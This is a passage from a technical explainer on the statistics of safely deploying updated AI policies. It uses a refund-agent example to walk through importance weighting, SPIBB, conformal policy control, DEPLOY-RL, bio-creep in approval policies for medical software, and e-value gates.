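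If version 7 chooses its actions with some randomness, the shop can still estimate version 8's score from the records by a method called importance weighting. Let x be a request, a an action and r̄(x, a) the average score that follows. Call the incumbent's policy π₇ and the candidate's π₈. The candidate's expected performance is

V(π₈) = E[ Σₐ π₈(a|x) r̄(x, a) ].

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₇(a|x) changes nothing:

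V(π₈) = E[ Σₐ π₇(a|x) · (π₈(a|x)/π₇(a|x)) · r̄(x, a) ].

The sum now weights each action by the incumbent's probability of choosing it, so the expression is an average over the incumbent's records, with each score r multiplied by the weight π₈(a|x)/π₇(a|x). The engineers never have to run version 8 on a customer, because they need only the probability that it would have taken each recorded action.

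Suppose version 7 grants borderline requests with probability 0.7. Out of 1,000 such requests, it grants 700, and 560 of those customers order again. It refuses 300, and 120 of those customers order again. Its score is (560 + 120)/1,000 = 0.68. Version 8 would grant with probability 0.9, so each granted request gets a weight of 0.9/0.7 and each refused one a weight of 0.1/0.3. The weighted total is 560 × 0.9/0.7 + 120 × 0.1/0.3 = 720 + 40 = 760, and the estimate for version 8 is 0.76.

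The identity holds only under certain conditions, which *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out for the case of two actions. The incumbent must take each action with a probability of at least κ, where κ is greater than zero. If version 7 always refuses claims for parcels lost more than six weeks ago, its records contain no evidence about granting them. The incumbent's choice must also depend only on information in the record. If staff sometimes overrode the agent after a phone call that nobody logged, the comparison between granted and refused requests would mislead. Even when these conditions hold, a small κ increases the number of records needed, because weights can be as large as 1/κ. At κ = 0.05 the weighted scores range up to 20, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 400 times as many records as it does for scores between 0 and 1.

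Thomas and colleagues built high-confidence policy improvement on this identity. Their algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the records and tests it on the rest. To test the candidate, it computes importance-weighted scores and uses them to derive a lower confidence bound on its performance. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if that bound is above the performance floor, which can be the incumbent's own performance.

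The division matters because a search picks out candidates that happened to do well on the data it used. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that each lost slightly more than the permitted amount. When the gate tested all of them at the 5% level and could pick any that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A series of updates creates a similar problem over time.

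The method engineers use to calculate the bound also affects how far the stated error probability can be trusted. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) review the options in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. Bounds based on concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, tend to be conservative. Bounds that treat the weighted average as normally distributed rely on an assumption that is false for small samples, and a bound based on resampling the data tends to be too optimistic.

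Importance weighting works well when each record contains one decision. In a conversation with many steps, the weight of the whole conversation is the product of the weights at each step, and its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose every step is a choice like the borderline refund above, with weights of 9/7 and 1/3. The average squared weight is 1.19 for one step, 5.7 for ten and about 6,100 for fifty. At fifty steps, a typical conversation has a weight of about 1/2,000, while a very rare one in which the incumbent granted every time has a weight of more than 280,000. By a common rule of thumb, the number of records divided by the average squared weight gives the equivalent number of ordinary observations, which is fewer than two for ten thousand conversations of fifty steps.

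### Keeping the incumbent where the evidence is weak

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. A candidate that handles damaged goods better than the current system but missing parcels worse may fail, and the shop then loses the improvement too. Several newer methods let the candidate differ from the current system only where the records support a change.

Sawarni and colleagues do this by letting the learner abstain. On half of the training data, their algorithm finds the policy with the best estimated score and collects the other policies that score nearly as well. It turns each of these into an abstaining policy, which follows the best policy where the two agree and abstains where they disagree. It then uses the other half of the data to pick the best abstaining policy, giving a small bonus for abstaining. A larger bonus makes the chosen policy more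 cautious. The algorithm fills every abstention with the incumbent's decision and tests the combined policy on separate data. It tries the bonuses in increasing order and returns the first combined policy that passes. Because it may run several tests, it divides the error probability by the number of bonuses.

The experiments used synthetic data with five bonus levels, varied the noise and the room for improvement over the incumbent, and repeated each setting 100 times. At a nominal 5% level, the method returned a policy worse than the incumbent in no more than 5% of more than 2,000 runs. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method without abstention was better. Because the test uses a normal approximation, the 5% limit was observed in these simulations but is not proven for small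 samples. The method handles only single decisions between two actions.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, covers longer sequences of actions. It treats the task as a Markov decision process, a model with a fixed number of states in which each action leads to a next state and a reward with certain probabilities. For the refund agent, a state might be "parcel missing, no photo yet", and the actions might be to ask for evidence, send a replacement, pay or refuse.

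The engineers count how often each state-action pair occurs in the incumbent's records and use the counts to estimate the probabilities and rewards. An ordinary learner would then look for the best policy in the estimated model. Simão and colleagues report that this often goes badly because, even on very small tasks, at least one pair is almost always missing from the records, and the learner may choose an action that looks good only because the estimate is wrong.

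SPIBB sets a threshold, N, and the new policy copies the incumbent's probability exactly for any pair with fewer than N records. It moves the remaining probability in each state to whichever well-recorded action is best in the estimated model. Suppose that for missing parcels version 7 pays with probability 0.5, sends a replacement with probability 0.3, and refuses or asks for evidence with probability 0.1 each. In 1,000 records, the counts are about 500, 300, 100 and 100. With a threshold of 200, the new policy still refuses 10% of the time and asks for evidence 10% of the time. For the other 80%, it takes whichever of paying or replacing does better in the model.

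The theorem, as Simão and colleagues restate it, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's true performance is no more than ζ below the incumbent's, where

ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) √( (2/N) ln( 2SA·2ˢ / δ ) ) − (predicted gain).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor from the definition of expected performance, V is the largest possible total reward, and the predicted gain is the improvement calculated using the estimated model. The first term accounts for how wrong that model might be. If the predicted gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual improvement.

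For a small version of the refund task, with ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 200 records makes the first term about 15V. Total rewards lie between −V and V, so no policy can do more than 2V worse than the current one, and the theorem therefore rules out no possible loss. To reduce the first term to 0.1V, the shop would need about 4.6 million records of every state-action pair that the new policy may change. At ten steps per request, the shop collects 3.65 million records a year across all 40 pairs. Even if every pair occurred equally often, collecting enough records would take about 50 years.

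Later proofs have improved the formula. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses a bound that depends on the number of states only through its logarithm. This reduces the required threshold about seventeenfold for 500 states and six actions, but it makes little difference for the ten-state refund task, where the threshold is still about 4 million.

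In practice, researchers choose the threshold by hand and then calculate the loss the theorem permits. Engelen and colleagues used thresholds of 200 and 1,000. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, the permitted loss was 41.36 at 200 and 19.09 at 1,000. In Taxi, a standard test problem where the agent drives a passenger across a grid, the permitted loss was about 2,895. Delivering a passenger earns 20 points, if they kept the usual scoring.

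The paper contributes two techniques for getting more out of the same records. First, the algorithm can pool the counts for pairs that an engineer knows share the same unknown probabilities. The shop might know, for example, that the chance of a lost parcel turning up is the same for shoes and for books. Second, before looking at the data, the algorithm can discard actions that could not be optimal under any probabilities. In experiments with 1,024 random seeds per problem, each technique reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some problems. On others they had no effect, because there was nothing to pool or discard. A more exact way of discarding actions was impractical. One solver took six hours to establish that it could not remove any pairs, and another had not finished after twelve.

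In three of the five problems, some seeds produced a policy worse than the incumbent, and pooling made these losses more severe because one wrong estimate then affected many pairs. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is weak support for the guarantee when the permitted losses are as large as those in Taxi. The better argument for SPIBB at these thresholds is the empirical result that raising the threshold reduced the losses while preserving most of the saving in data.

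### Softer limits and unknown incumbents

A hard threshold treats a pair with 199 records as unknown and one with 200 as known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget, ε, for changes to the policy in each state. The algorithm multiplies the change in each action's probability by an error term that shrinks as records accumulate, and the total for the state may not exceed ε. If the new policy is also at least as good as the incumbent in every state of the estimated model, judged one step at a time, then with probability at least 1 − δ it performs at most εV/(1−γ) worse than the incumbent from any starting state.

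For the ten-state refund task, a permitted loss of 0.1V requires ε = 0.01. Suppose one action in a state has 10,000 records and another has 100. The error terms are about 0.04 and 0.38, so the algorithm may move up to about 2.4 percentage points of probability from one action to the other. This change is very small, but the guarantee is meaningful with an amount of data the shop could have. Nadjahi and colleagues consider the condition on every state conservative, and their algorithms are certain to meet it only if stopped after one round of improvement. For more rounds, they prove a looser bound that depends on an extra assumption about how errors spread from state to state.

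All of these methods require the incumbent's probabilities. If human staff handled the requests before the agent arrived, the shop has their decisions but no formula for them. Simão and colleagues show that one can estimate the probabilities from the same records and keep a guarantee. The permitted loss increases by

(2R/(1−γ)) √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n ),

where R is the largest reward in one step, n is the number of recorded conversations and δ′ is an extra error probability, which counts twice. With 10,000 conversations and δ′ = 0.01, the refund task's margin would grow by about 0.17V and the error probability by two percentage points. That is small compared with the margin SPIBB already needs at practical thresholds.

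### Why TRPO and PPO do not carry the guarantee

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, has far too many states for anyone to count. The best-known algorithms there that limit the size of each update are Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015 and 2017. Their starting point was a bound that extends Kakade and Langford's result to policies in general:

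J(new) ≥ J(old) + G − (4Aγ/(1−γ)²) D.

G is the gain predicted by scoring the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visits. A is the largest amount by which any action in any state is better or worse than the old policy's average there. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two policies in any state. An algorithm that increased the right-hand side at every update would improve the policy every time.

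The penalty is too large for this to be practical. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the factor in front of D is 39,600. TRPO commonly uses a divergence limit of 0.01, which gives a penalty of 396. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so with that limit the bound can't rule out even the largest possible loss.

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence averaged over the sampled states. A policy can stay within this limit and still change completely in a rarely visited state. TRPO also estimates the gain from a finite sample, without a confidence bound on the error.

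PPO does not strictly limit how far an update can move the policy. Once the ratio between the new and old probability of a good sampled action rises above a set value, often 1.1 or 1.2, the training objective stops rewarding further increases. The ratio can still go past that value, because the same network parameters determine the policy in all states, and a change that helps in one state can shift the probabilities in another. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes this clipping as removing the incentive to leave the neighbourhood of the old policy, and notes that an idealised PPO improves with every update. The idealised version assumes that there are finitely many states, that all of them are sampled, that the value of each action is known exactly, and that the best update is found exactly. Training a large network on sampled data meets none of the last three conditions.

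These algorithms are also a poor fit for a fixed set of records. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that the result is too conservative if engineers tie every update to the original incumbent. If engineers tie each update to the previous one, the small steps add up, and training ends at the same policy that an unrestricted search of the estimated model would find. SPIBB avoids this because its limits depend on how much data supports each change.

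### Deep SPI

Delgrange and colleagues try to close the gap for systems that learn online, from fresh experience with the current policy. They require the ratio of new to old action probabilities to stay between 2 − C and C in every state, for some C between 1 and 2. They prove that, if there are finitely many states and values are exact, the best update within these limits improves performance each time and the policy converges to the optimum.

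A further theorem covers large problems, where the agent learns a compressed representation of its situation and a model of what happens next. If the ratio stays below 1/γ, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the learned model minus a margin ζ. This margin is proportional to the length of an episode and to the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states. The engineers can measure those errors on the current policy's own experience, so the approach is feasible in problems where counting is not. The main theorem uses the true average errors, and a version in an appendix adds confidence bounds.

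The condition on the ratio is strict. At γ = 0.99, the ratio must stay below 1.0101, so one update can raise an action's probability from 0.300 to at most 0.303. PPO's usual settings are ten or twenty times looser.

The margin can also be large. For example, refund conversations might last ten steps on average, with γ = 0.9, a largest ratio of 1.05 and rewards of at most 1 per step, so the total reward averages at most 10. If the model predicts next states perfectly and misjudges rewards by 0.01 on average, the theorem gives ζ ≈ 3.2. To guarantee any improvement, the engineers would need a predicted gain of about a third of the maximum, and an update that changes no probability by more than 5% is unlikely to produce one that large.

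The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, uses a penalty like PPO's instead of the strict limits, because Delgrange and colleagues found the limits much harder to enforce. It subtracts the model's prediction errors from the estimated value of each action before clipping, so that improving the representation is less likely to push the policy too far. They tested it on 57 Atari games, adding randomness by repeating the agent's previous action 30% of the time. DeepSPI scored better overall than PPO, both with and without the same model-learning losses added directly. In a small maze designed with two similar-looking positions that require different actions, PPO confused the positions and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI told them apart and earned about 8. The theorem with ζ most directly addresses training the policy on simulated experience from the learned model, but a variant that did this had a lower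 median score than the baselines.

DeepSPI uses a penalty, which doesn't ensure that any given update satisfies the ratio limit, so Delgrange and colleagues claim too much when they describe the algorithm as retaining the theoretical guarantees. The results of the main experiments include game scores and model errors but no values of ζ. A developer could compare the old and new probabilities after each update, but only in the sampled states.

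The shop can still train version 8 with PPO or DeepSPI, but it then has to freeze version 8 and run the paired test. The test's guarantee doesn't depend on the training method.

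## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

If version 8 fails the paired test, the engineers have to withdraw it, even if most of its changes are improvements. SPIBB can keep some of the changes, but the engineers must count records for every state and action. They can instead combine versions 7 and 8 and limit how much more often the combined system may take any action than version 7 does.

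An elementary bound shows why this limits harm. Let π₀ be the safe policy, π the new one and h(x, a) ≥ 0 the harm that action a does on request x. If π never makes any action more than three times as likely as π₀ does, then for every request

Σₐ π(a|x) h(x, a) ≤ 3 Σₐ π₀(a|x) h(x, a),

so the new policy's expected harm is at most three times the safe policy's. If version 7 discloses customer data on 1 request in 100,000, the new policy does so on at most 3 in 100,000, and nobody has to know in advance which replies are dangerous. The limit must apply to the whole reply, however. If the agent writes a reply in 50 steps and may triple the probability of each step, the whole reply could become 3⁵⁰ times as likely.

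The bound covers the worst case, in which every action that becomes more likely is harmful. Version 7's records may show that many of these actions are harmless, which would justify a larger departure. Engineers using methods such as TRPO usually find the size of the departure by trial and error. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a limit on harm and uses the safe policy's records to calculate how far the new policy may depart from it. The method builds on conformal risk control, which uses held-out data to set a control parameter so that the expected loss on the next case stays under a chosen limit.

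### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a finished model with one adjustable setting. Suppose the refund agent gives each decision a confidence score. It decides a request alone if the score is above a threshold λ and passes the rest to staff. The loss on a request is 1 if the agent decides it alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. To keep the expected loss at or below α = 5%, the shop does the following:

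1. Staff judge the agent's decisions on n = 1,000 new requests.
2. For each threshold, the engineers count the wrong decisions that the agent would have made alone.
3. They add one imaginary request with the largest possible loss, B, which is 1 here, and divide the total by n + 1.
4. They choose the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α.

In this case the agent may make up to 49 wrong decisions alone, because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%.

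The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the engineers also know the loss on the next request. They could then choose the lowest threshold, λ′, at which the average loss over all 1,001 requests is at most 5%. If the requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next request is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most 5%. In practice, the engineers don't know the next loss, so they assume it is as large as possible, and their threshold is therefore at least λ′. A higher threshold sends more requests to staff and never increases the loss, so the expected loss at their threshold is also at most 5%.

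The last step requires a monotone loss, one that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Some useful losses are not monotone. Suppose a medical chatbot's answer contains four claims, two of them false, and a filter removes low-confidence claims. If a stricter filter removes a true claim first, the false share of the answer rises from a half to two thirds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses of this kind the method can fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Their repair replaces each loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one. The guarantee then holds, but the resulting settings can be far too cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

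Later work relaxes the monotonicity requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a monotone loss makes the chosen setting stable when the data change slightly, and that this stability is enough to control the risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for general bounded losses, in which the expected loss may exceed the limit by an amount of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings tried and n is the number of cases. For 100 settings and 1,000 cases, this is about 0.07 ignoring constants, which is more than the shop's entire 5% limit.

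### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues face the same difficulty because their control parameter changes how often the agent takes each action and leaves the harm from each action as it was. They cap the new policy at β times the safe one and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π₈(a|x), β π₇(a|x) ).

Take the borderline requests again, of which version 7 grants 70% and version 8 would grant 90%. The shop wants to limit one kind of harm, that a customer who receives a refund makes a false claim within the next month. In version 7's records of 1,000 borderline requests, this happened after 105 of the 700 refunds. For each cap, the engineers estimate the harm as

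( Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ),

where ℓᵢ is the recorded harm and wᵢ is its importance weight, with the capped policy in place of version 8. The terms with w_max, the largest weight the next request could have, again assume the worst about that request.

| Cap β | Grant, after capping | Refuse, after capping | Grant, after rescaling | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 10.6% |
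| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 13.2% |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 13.6% |

The lowest cap reproduces version 7 and the highest reproduces version 8. The engineers start at the lowest cap, raise it until the estimate exceeds the limit, and choose the previous cap. With a limit of 12%, they choose 0.5, and the agent grants 78% of borderline requests. A finer grid would allow a cap of about 0.55. Rescaling can push the actual ratio above the cap. At β = 1, the agent grants 1.25 times as often as version 7, so anyone who applies the elementary bound must use 1.25 instead of 1.

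The direction of the search matters because estimates contain errors. If the engineers took the boldest cap with an acceptable estimate, they would tend to pick one that looked safe by luck. Searching from the cautious end reduces this problem but does not remove it. For the related method with an adjustable loss, Prinster and colleagues construct an example in which the same kind of search ends with an expected loss 1.5 times the limit.

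The system can't rescale the probabilities of all possible written replies, so it uses rejection sampling at run time. It draws a reply from version 8, keeps it with probability βπ₇/π₈ (or always, if that number is above 1), and otherwise draws again. With a cap of 0.5 on borderline requests, it keeps 39% of the grants and all the refusals, which takes about 2.2 draws per request. It can instead draw from version 7 and keep each reply with probability π₈/(βπ₇), which takes 1.1 draws here. The shop can change its limit later without retraining either version, but it needs both versions' probabilities for every reply it draws.

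### The theorem and its stability condition

If version 7's expected harm is at most α, the theorem guarantees that the expected harm of the capped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε.

The number ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on single records. Suppose the engineers choose the cap twice, from two sets of records that differ in one record. The stability condition is that the difference between the two caps, divided by the smaller cap, is at most ε on average. For the shop's limit of 12%, an ε of 1% raises the guaranteed limit to 12.9%, and an ε of 10% raises it to 20.8%.

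The theorem also requires the capped policy to change smoothly with the cap, which the design ensures. If engineers raise the cap by 10%, no action's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of 1.1. In the version with an adjustable loss, the loss itself must be smooth, and engineers often can't check that.

The theorem covers only the exact weights, but the software uses approximations. After several updates, the records come from several policies, and the exact weights involve a sum over every possible order of the records. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all the past policies as one mixture, and they estimate w_max from the largest weight in a sample.

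The extra term is a serious problem for rare and severe harms. If the shop limits disclosures to 1 in 10,000 requests, the extra term is almost equal to ε, so the cap would have to change by much less than one part in 10,000 on average when one record changes. The elementary bound is more useful here because it requires only bounds on version 7's disclosure rate and on the largest ratio between the two policies.

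### Three experiments

The medical experiment tested the version with an adjustable loss, so it provides no direct evidence about capped policies. Prinster and colleagues used an existing data set in which GPT-4o had split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into separate claims, and they removed the claims with low confidence. The loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the loss stayed at or below every target they tried. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, including the repair that makes each loss monotone, and often kept many more.

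In the active learning experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, which covered robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues used an artificial rule to mark some records as forbidden and set a target of 20% forbidden choices. The capped policy met the target while its prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without a cap.

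The biomolecular experiment used artificial test functions that imitate molecule design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of them infeasible. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon exceeded 80%. With a cap, it followed the chosen target, and targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In another test, on a two-dimensional search problem, the capped method stayed well below a target of 40%, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings tried.

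These results support the claim that engineers can set a risk level directly and get roughly that level. But the stated targets for capped policies were 20% or higher, and the only consequence of a violation was a wasted trial. The results therefore provide little evidence about limits such as 1 in 10,000.

### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, judge each policy as a whole but add a third option, to abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge. Their policies control industrial processes. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which includes a distribution of operating conditions, 70% normal and 30% stressful. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of conditions drawn from this distribution.

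For each policy, the procedure simulates conditions close to the boundary between success and failure, and a neural network turns the results into a risk score p̂ between 0 and 1. The engineers calibrate the network on 500 other policies. Each gets an error of max(0, y − p̂), where y is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one, so the error is large when the network gives an unsafe policy a low risk score. The margin q is the 451st smallest error, roughly the 90th percentile. The procedure deploys a policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p̂ is above 0.05, and abstains otherwise.

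An unsafe policy that passes must have an error score of at least 0.95, far above q, and the chance that a new policy's error exceeds q is at most 10%. The probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed is therefore at most 10%. The share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be much higher. If the procedure examines 100 policies and deploys 20, of which 8 are unsafe, it wrongly approves 8% of the policies it examines, but 40% of those it deploys are unsafe.

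Jang and colleagues tested the procedure only in simulation, on a papermaking plant and a standard chemical process. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies, and 4.4% of the policies it deployed failed, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. The gap was smaller, 4.8% against 7.2%, when every method was set to decide on 85% of policies. The procedure's failure rate rose to 16.4% without the option to abstain, and to 19.4% when operating conditions differed from the contract by 30%.

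The refund shop would struggle to use this method. Jang and colleagues made their calibration policies by training with 28 random seeds for each of 18 combinations of settings, whereas the shop has only a handful of past versions. The new policy must also be exchangeable with the calibration policies, and it won't be if the engineers submit only the best of several candidates.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

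Conformal risk control, conformal policy control and DEPLOY-RL all give marginal guarantees, which hold on average. In conformal risk control, the average is over both the next case and the calibration data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A conditional guarantee would hold for a particular group of cases, or for the calibration data that the engineers drew.

An average over cases can hide a badly served group. Suppose the shop has set its threshold to keep wrong decisions by the agent alone under 5%:

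| Type of request | Requests per day | Wrong decisions by the agent alone | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Missing parcel | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The shop meets its limit overall, but customers with missing parcels face six times the permitted error rate. It can fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. With 100 recorded missing-parcel requests, the agent may make at most 4 wrong decisions without staff, since (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%. A group with fewer than 19 records can't pass at any threshold, so staff would have to handle all of its requests. The shop could instead use a single threshold, since Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it can control several risks at once by calculating a threshold for each and using the most cautious. Separate calibration protects only the groups the shop defines, and the error rate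 can still exceed the limit for a smaller group inside one of them.

The limit holds on average over calibration data, but the shop calibrates only once, so its own result may exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that it missed. They calibrated it on 1,000 images, tested it on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although the limited number of test images explains part of the spread. High-confidence policy improvement limits the chance that an unlucky draw of data leads to a bad policy, but it needs stronger evidence before it accepts a change.

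Prinster and colleagues consider a marginal guarantee natural for deployment decisions, which depend on whether a policy is safe across a population, but less informative about individual actions. That is reasonable when harms are small and spread evenly, but when one group bears most of the harm, a deployment decision also requires a figure for that group.

### When the safe policy is missing or inexperienced

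Conformal policy control starts from a policy whose risk is already within the limit, α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a weak requirement, because any existing system within the limit qualifies, and a user who knows little can choose a loose α. But a loose limit makes the claim less useful in a safety case. If version 7 discloses data on 1 request in 10,000 and the shop can accept only 1 in 100,000, the method cannot start from version 7, because even the lowest cap just returns version 7.

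If the shop chose a policy that is safe by construction, such as passing every request to staff, the agent would never decide a request itself. Any action that the safe policy never takes has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero under any cap.

A subtler problem arises when the safe policy takes an action very rarely. Suppose version 7 grants claims for long-lost parcels with probability 0.001 and version 8 would grant half of them. About one grant would appear in 1,000 records of such claims. If the customer who received it made no false claim afterwards, a limit of 12% permits a cap of about 79, and the agent may grant 13.6% of these claims. If the customer did make a false claim, the cap falls to about 34 and the share to 6.4%. One customer's behaviour thus changes the cap by more than a factor of two, and this instability increases ε in the theorem.

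The capped policy produces better evidence as it runs. It grants 13.6% of claims for long-lost parcels, so the next 1,000 such claims would add about 136 grants to the records. The shop can afford to learn about refunds this way because each mistaken payment costs at most 200 euros. But it can't deliberately let the agent disclose customers' addresses to find out which replies are dangerous.

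## Certifying a long series of changes

A test that limits the harm from one update can still let a series of updates do serious harm. Suppose the shop allows each new version of the refund agent to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. If twenty updates in a row each lose the full point, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, even though every test result was correct. The risk of passing a harmful update by chance also grows with the number of tests, with or without a margin. If the shop tests twenty harmful candidates independently and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

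Larger samples make it more likely that a candidate will pass when it is worse than the incumbent by less than the margin. Suppose a candidate is half a point worse, and the two versions disagree on 10% of requests. The candidate passes about a third of the time in a test on 6,200 requests, but almost always in a test on 100,000, because the larger test can establish that the loss is smaller than the margin.

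### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians know this gradual decline from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. A new drug wins approval because it is not much worse than an existing one, and then becomes the standard for the next drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that manufacturers update automatically. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if neither figure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved.

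They compared six policies:

| Policy | Condition for approving an update |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve |
| Blind | Always approve |
| Baseline | Pass a test at the 5% level against the original version |
| Reset | Pass a test at the 5% level against the latest approved version |
| BAC | Pass tests against every version approved so far, with at most 0.2 bad approvals expected in any window of 15 rounds |
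| BABR | As BAC, but each proven improvement increases the error allowance |

BAC compares each candidate with the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, an unacceptable candidate must pass the comparison with the first version it is too much worse than, so testing against many old versions does not increase the chance of a wrong approval.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two swapped roles each time. Each step was acceptable on its own, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Over 200 rounds, Reset approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79% to about 72%. Under Baseline, BAC and BABR, sensitivity and specificity stayed at about 78%.

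Baseline did badly in a second simulation, in which the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The original version scored about 70% on both measures. Baseline approved more than 40 updates and finished at 75%, because a version that had lost much of the earlier gain could still score higher than the original. Reset, BAC and BABR all finished at about 80%. For the refund agent, comparing each update only with version 7 would protect version 7's accuracy but none of the later improvements.

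The cautious policies were slower to adopt good updates. When a developer retrained the same model on more and more data, specificity averaged 86% over the run under BAC and 93% under Blind, although both finished at about 95%. Reset made very few bad approvals in this simulation, so the danger of creep depends on what the developer proposes. It is greatest when the proposals tend to get worse, for example when the developer is moving to cheaper models.

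The error guarantees for BAC and BABR assume a stable patient population. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, BAC finished with a version that scored 63%, while the original would have scored 77%. BAC's guarantee also resets as old tests leave the window, so over 200 rounds it still permits between two and three bad approvals on average. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that a fully automatic policy may not suit those who want both lasting control and fast approval of good updates. Experts could instead carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between. They also propose further research into more efficient automatic policies.

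### E-values

Newer methods for long series often measure evidence with an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is not acceptable. It is like the money a gambler holds after starting with 1 euro and betting that the candidate is better. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a simple version. Like the sign test, it counts only the requests that exactly one version gets right. For each of these, it multiplies the e-value by 1.5 if the candidate was right and by 0.5 if the incumbent was. If the versions are equally good, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. At a 5% error probability, the gate accepts the candidate once the e-value reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

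Suppose the candidate wins the first four disagreements. The e-value rises to 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. A loss then halves it to 2.5. Five more wins raise it to 19.2, just short of the threshold, and a sixth raises it to 28.8, so the gate accepts the candidate after eleven disagreements. If the candidate had won every time, eight disagreements would have been enough.

The engineers may check the e-value after every request and stop at any time. If the candidate is no better, every bet is fair or unfavourable, whatever happened before it, so no rule for when to stop can raise the expected final value above 1. In that case, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, engineers who stopped at 20 would have an expected final value above 0.05 × 20 = 1. By contrast, the sign test's 5% limit holds only if the engineers look once, at a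 sample whose size they fixed in advance.

The size of the bet affects how easily a good candidate passes. If a candidate wins six out of ten disagreements, PACE's factors multiply the e-value by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.71 over ten typical disagreements, so the evidence usually shrinks even though the candidate is better. Factors of 1.2 and 0.8 multiply it by about 1.22, and it then takes about 150 disagreements on average to reach 20. For an 80% chance of acceptance, the shop would have to allow up to about 220 disagreements. The sign test would need only a little over 150 because it doesn't allow the shop to stop early.

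Wu and colleagues divide the initial stake among several bet sizes and add up the results, so they don't have to guess the right size. The total is still a valid e-value. Reporting only the most successful bet would not be valid, because it may have succeeded by luck.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine divides a total error probability, δ, among all the tests in a series. Wu and colleagues require the developer to set the share αₖ for each test k before seeing that test's data, and the shares must sum to at most δ.

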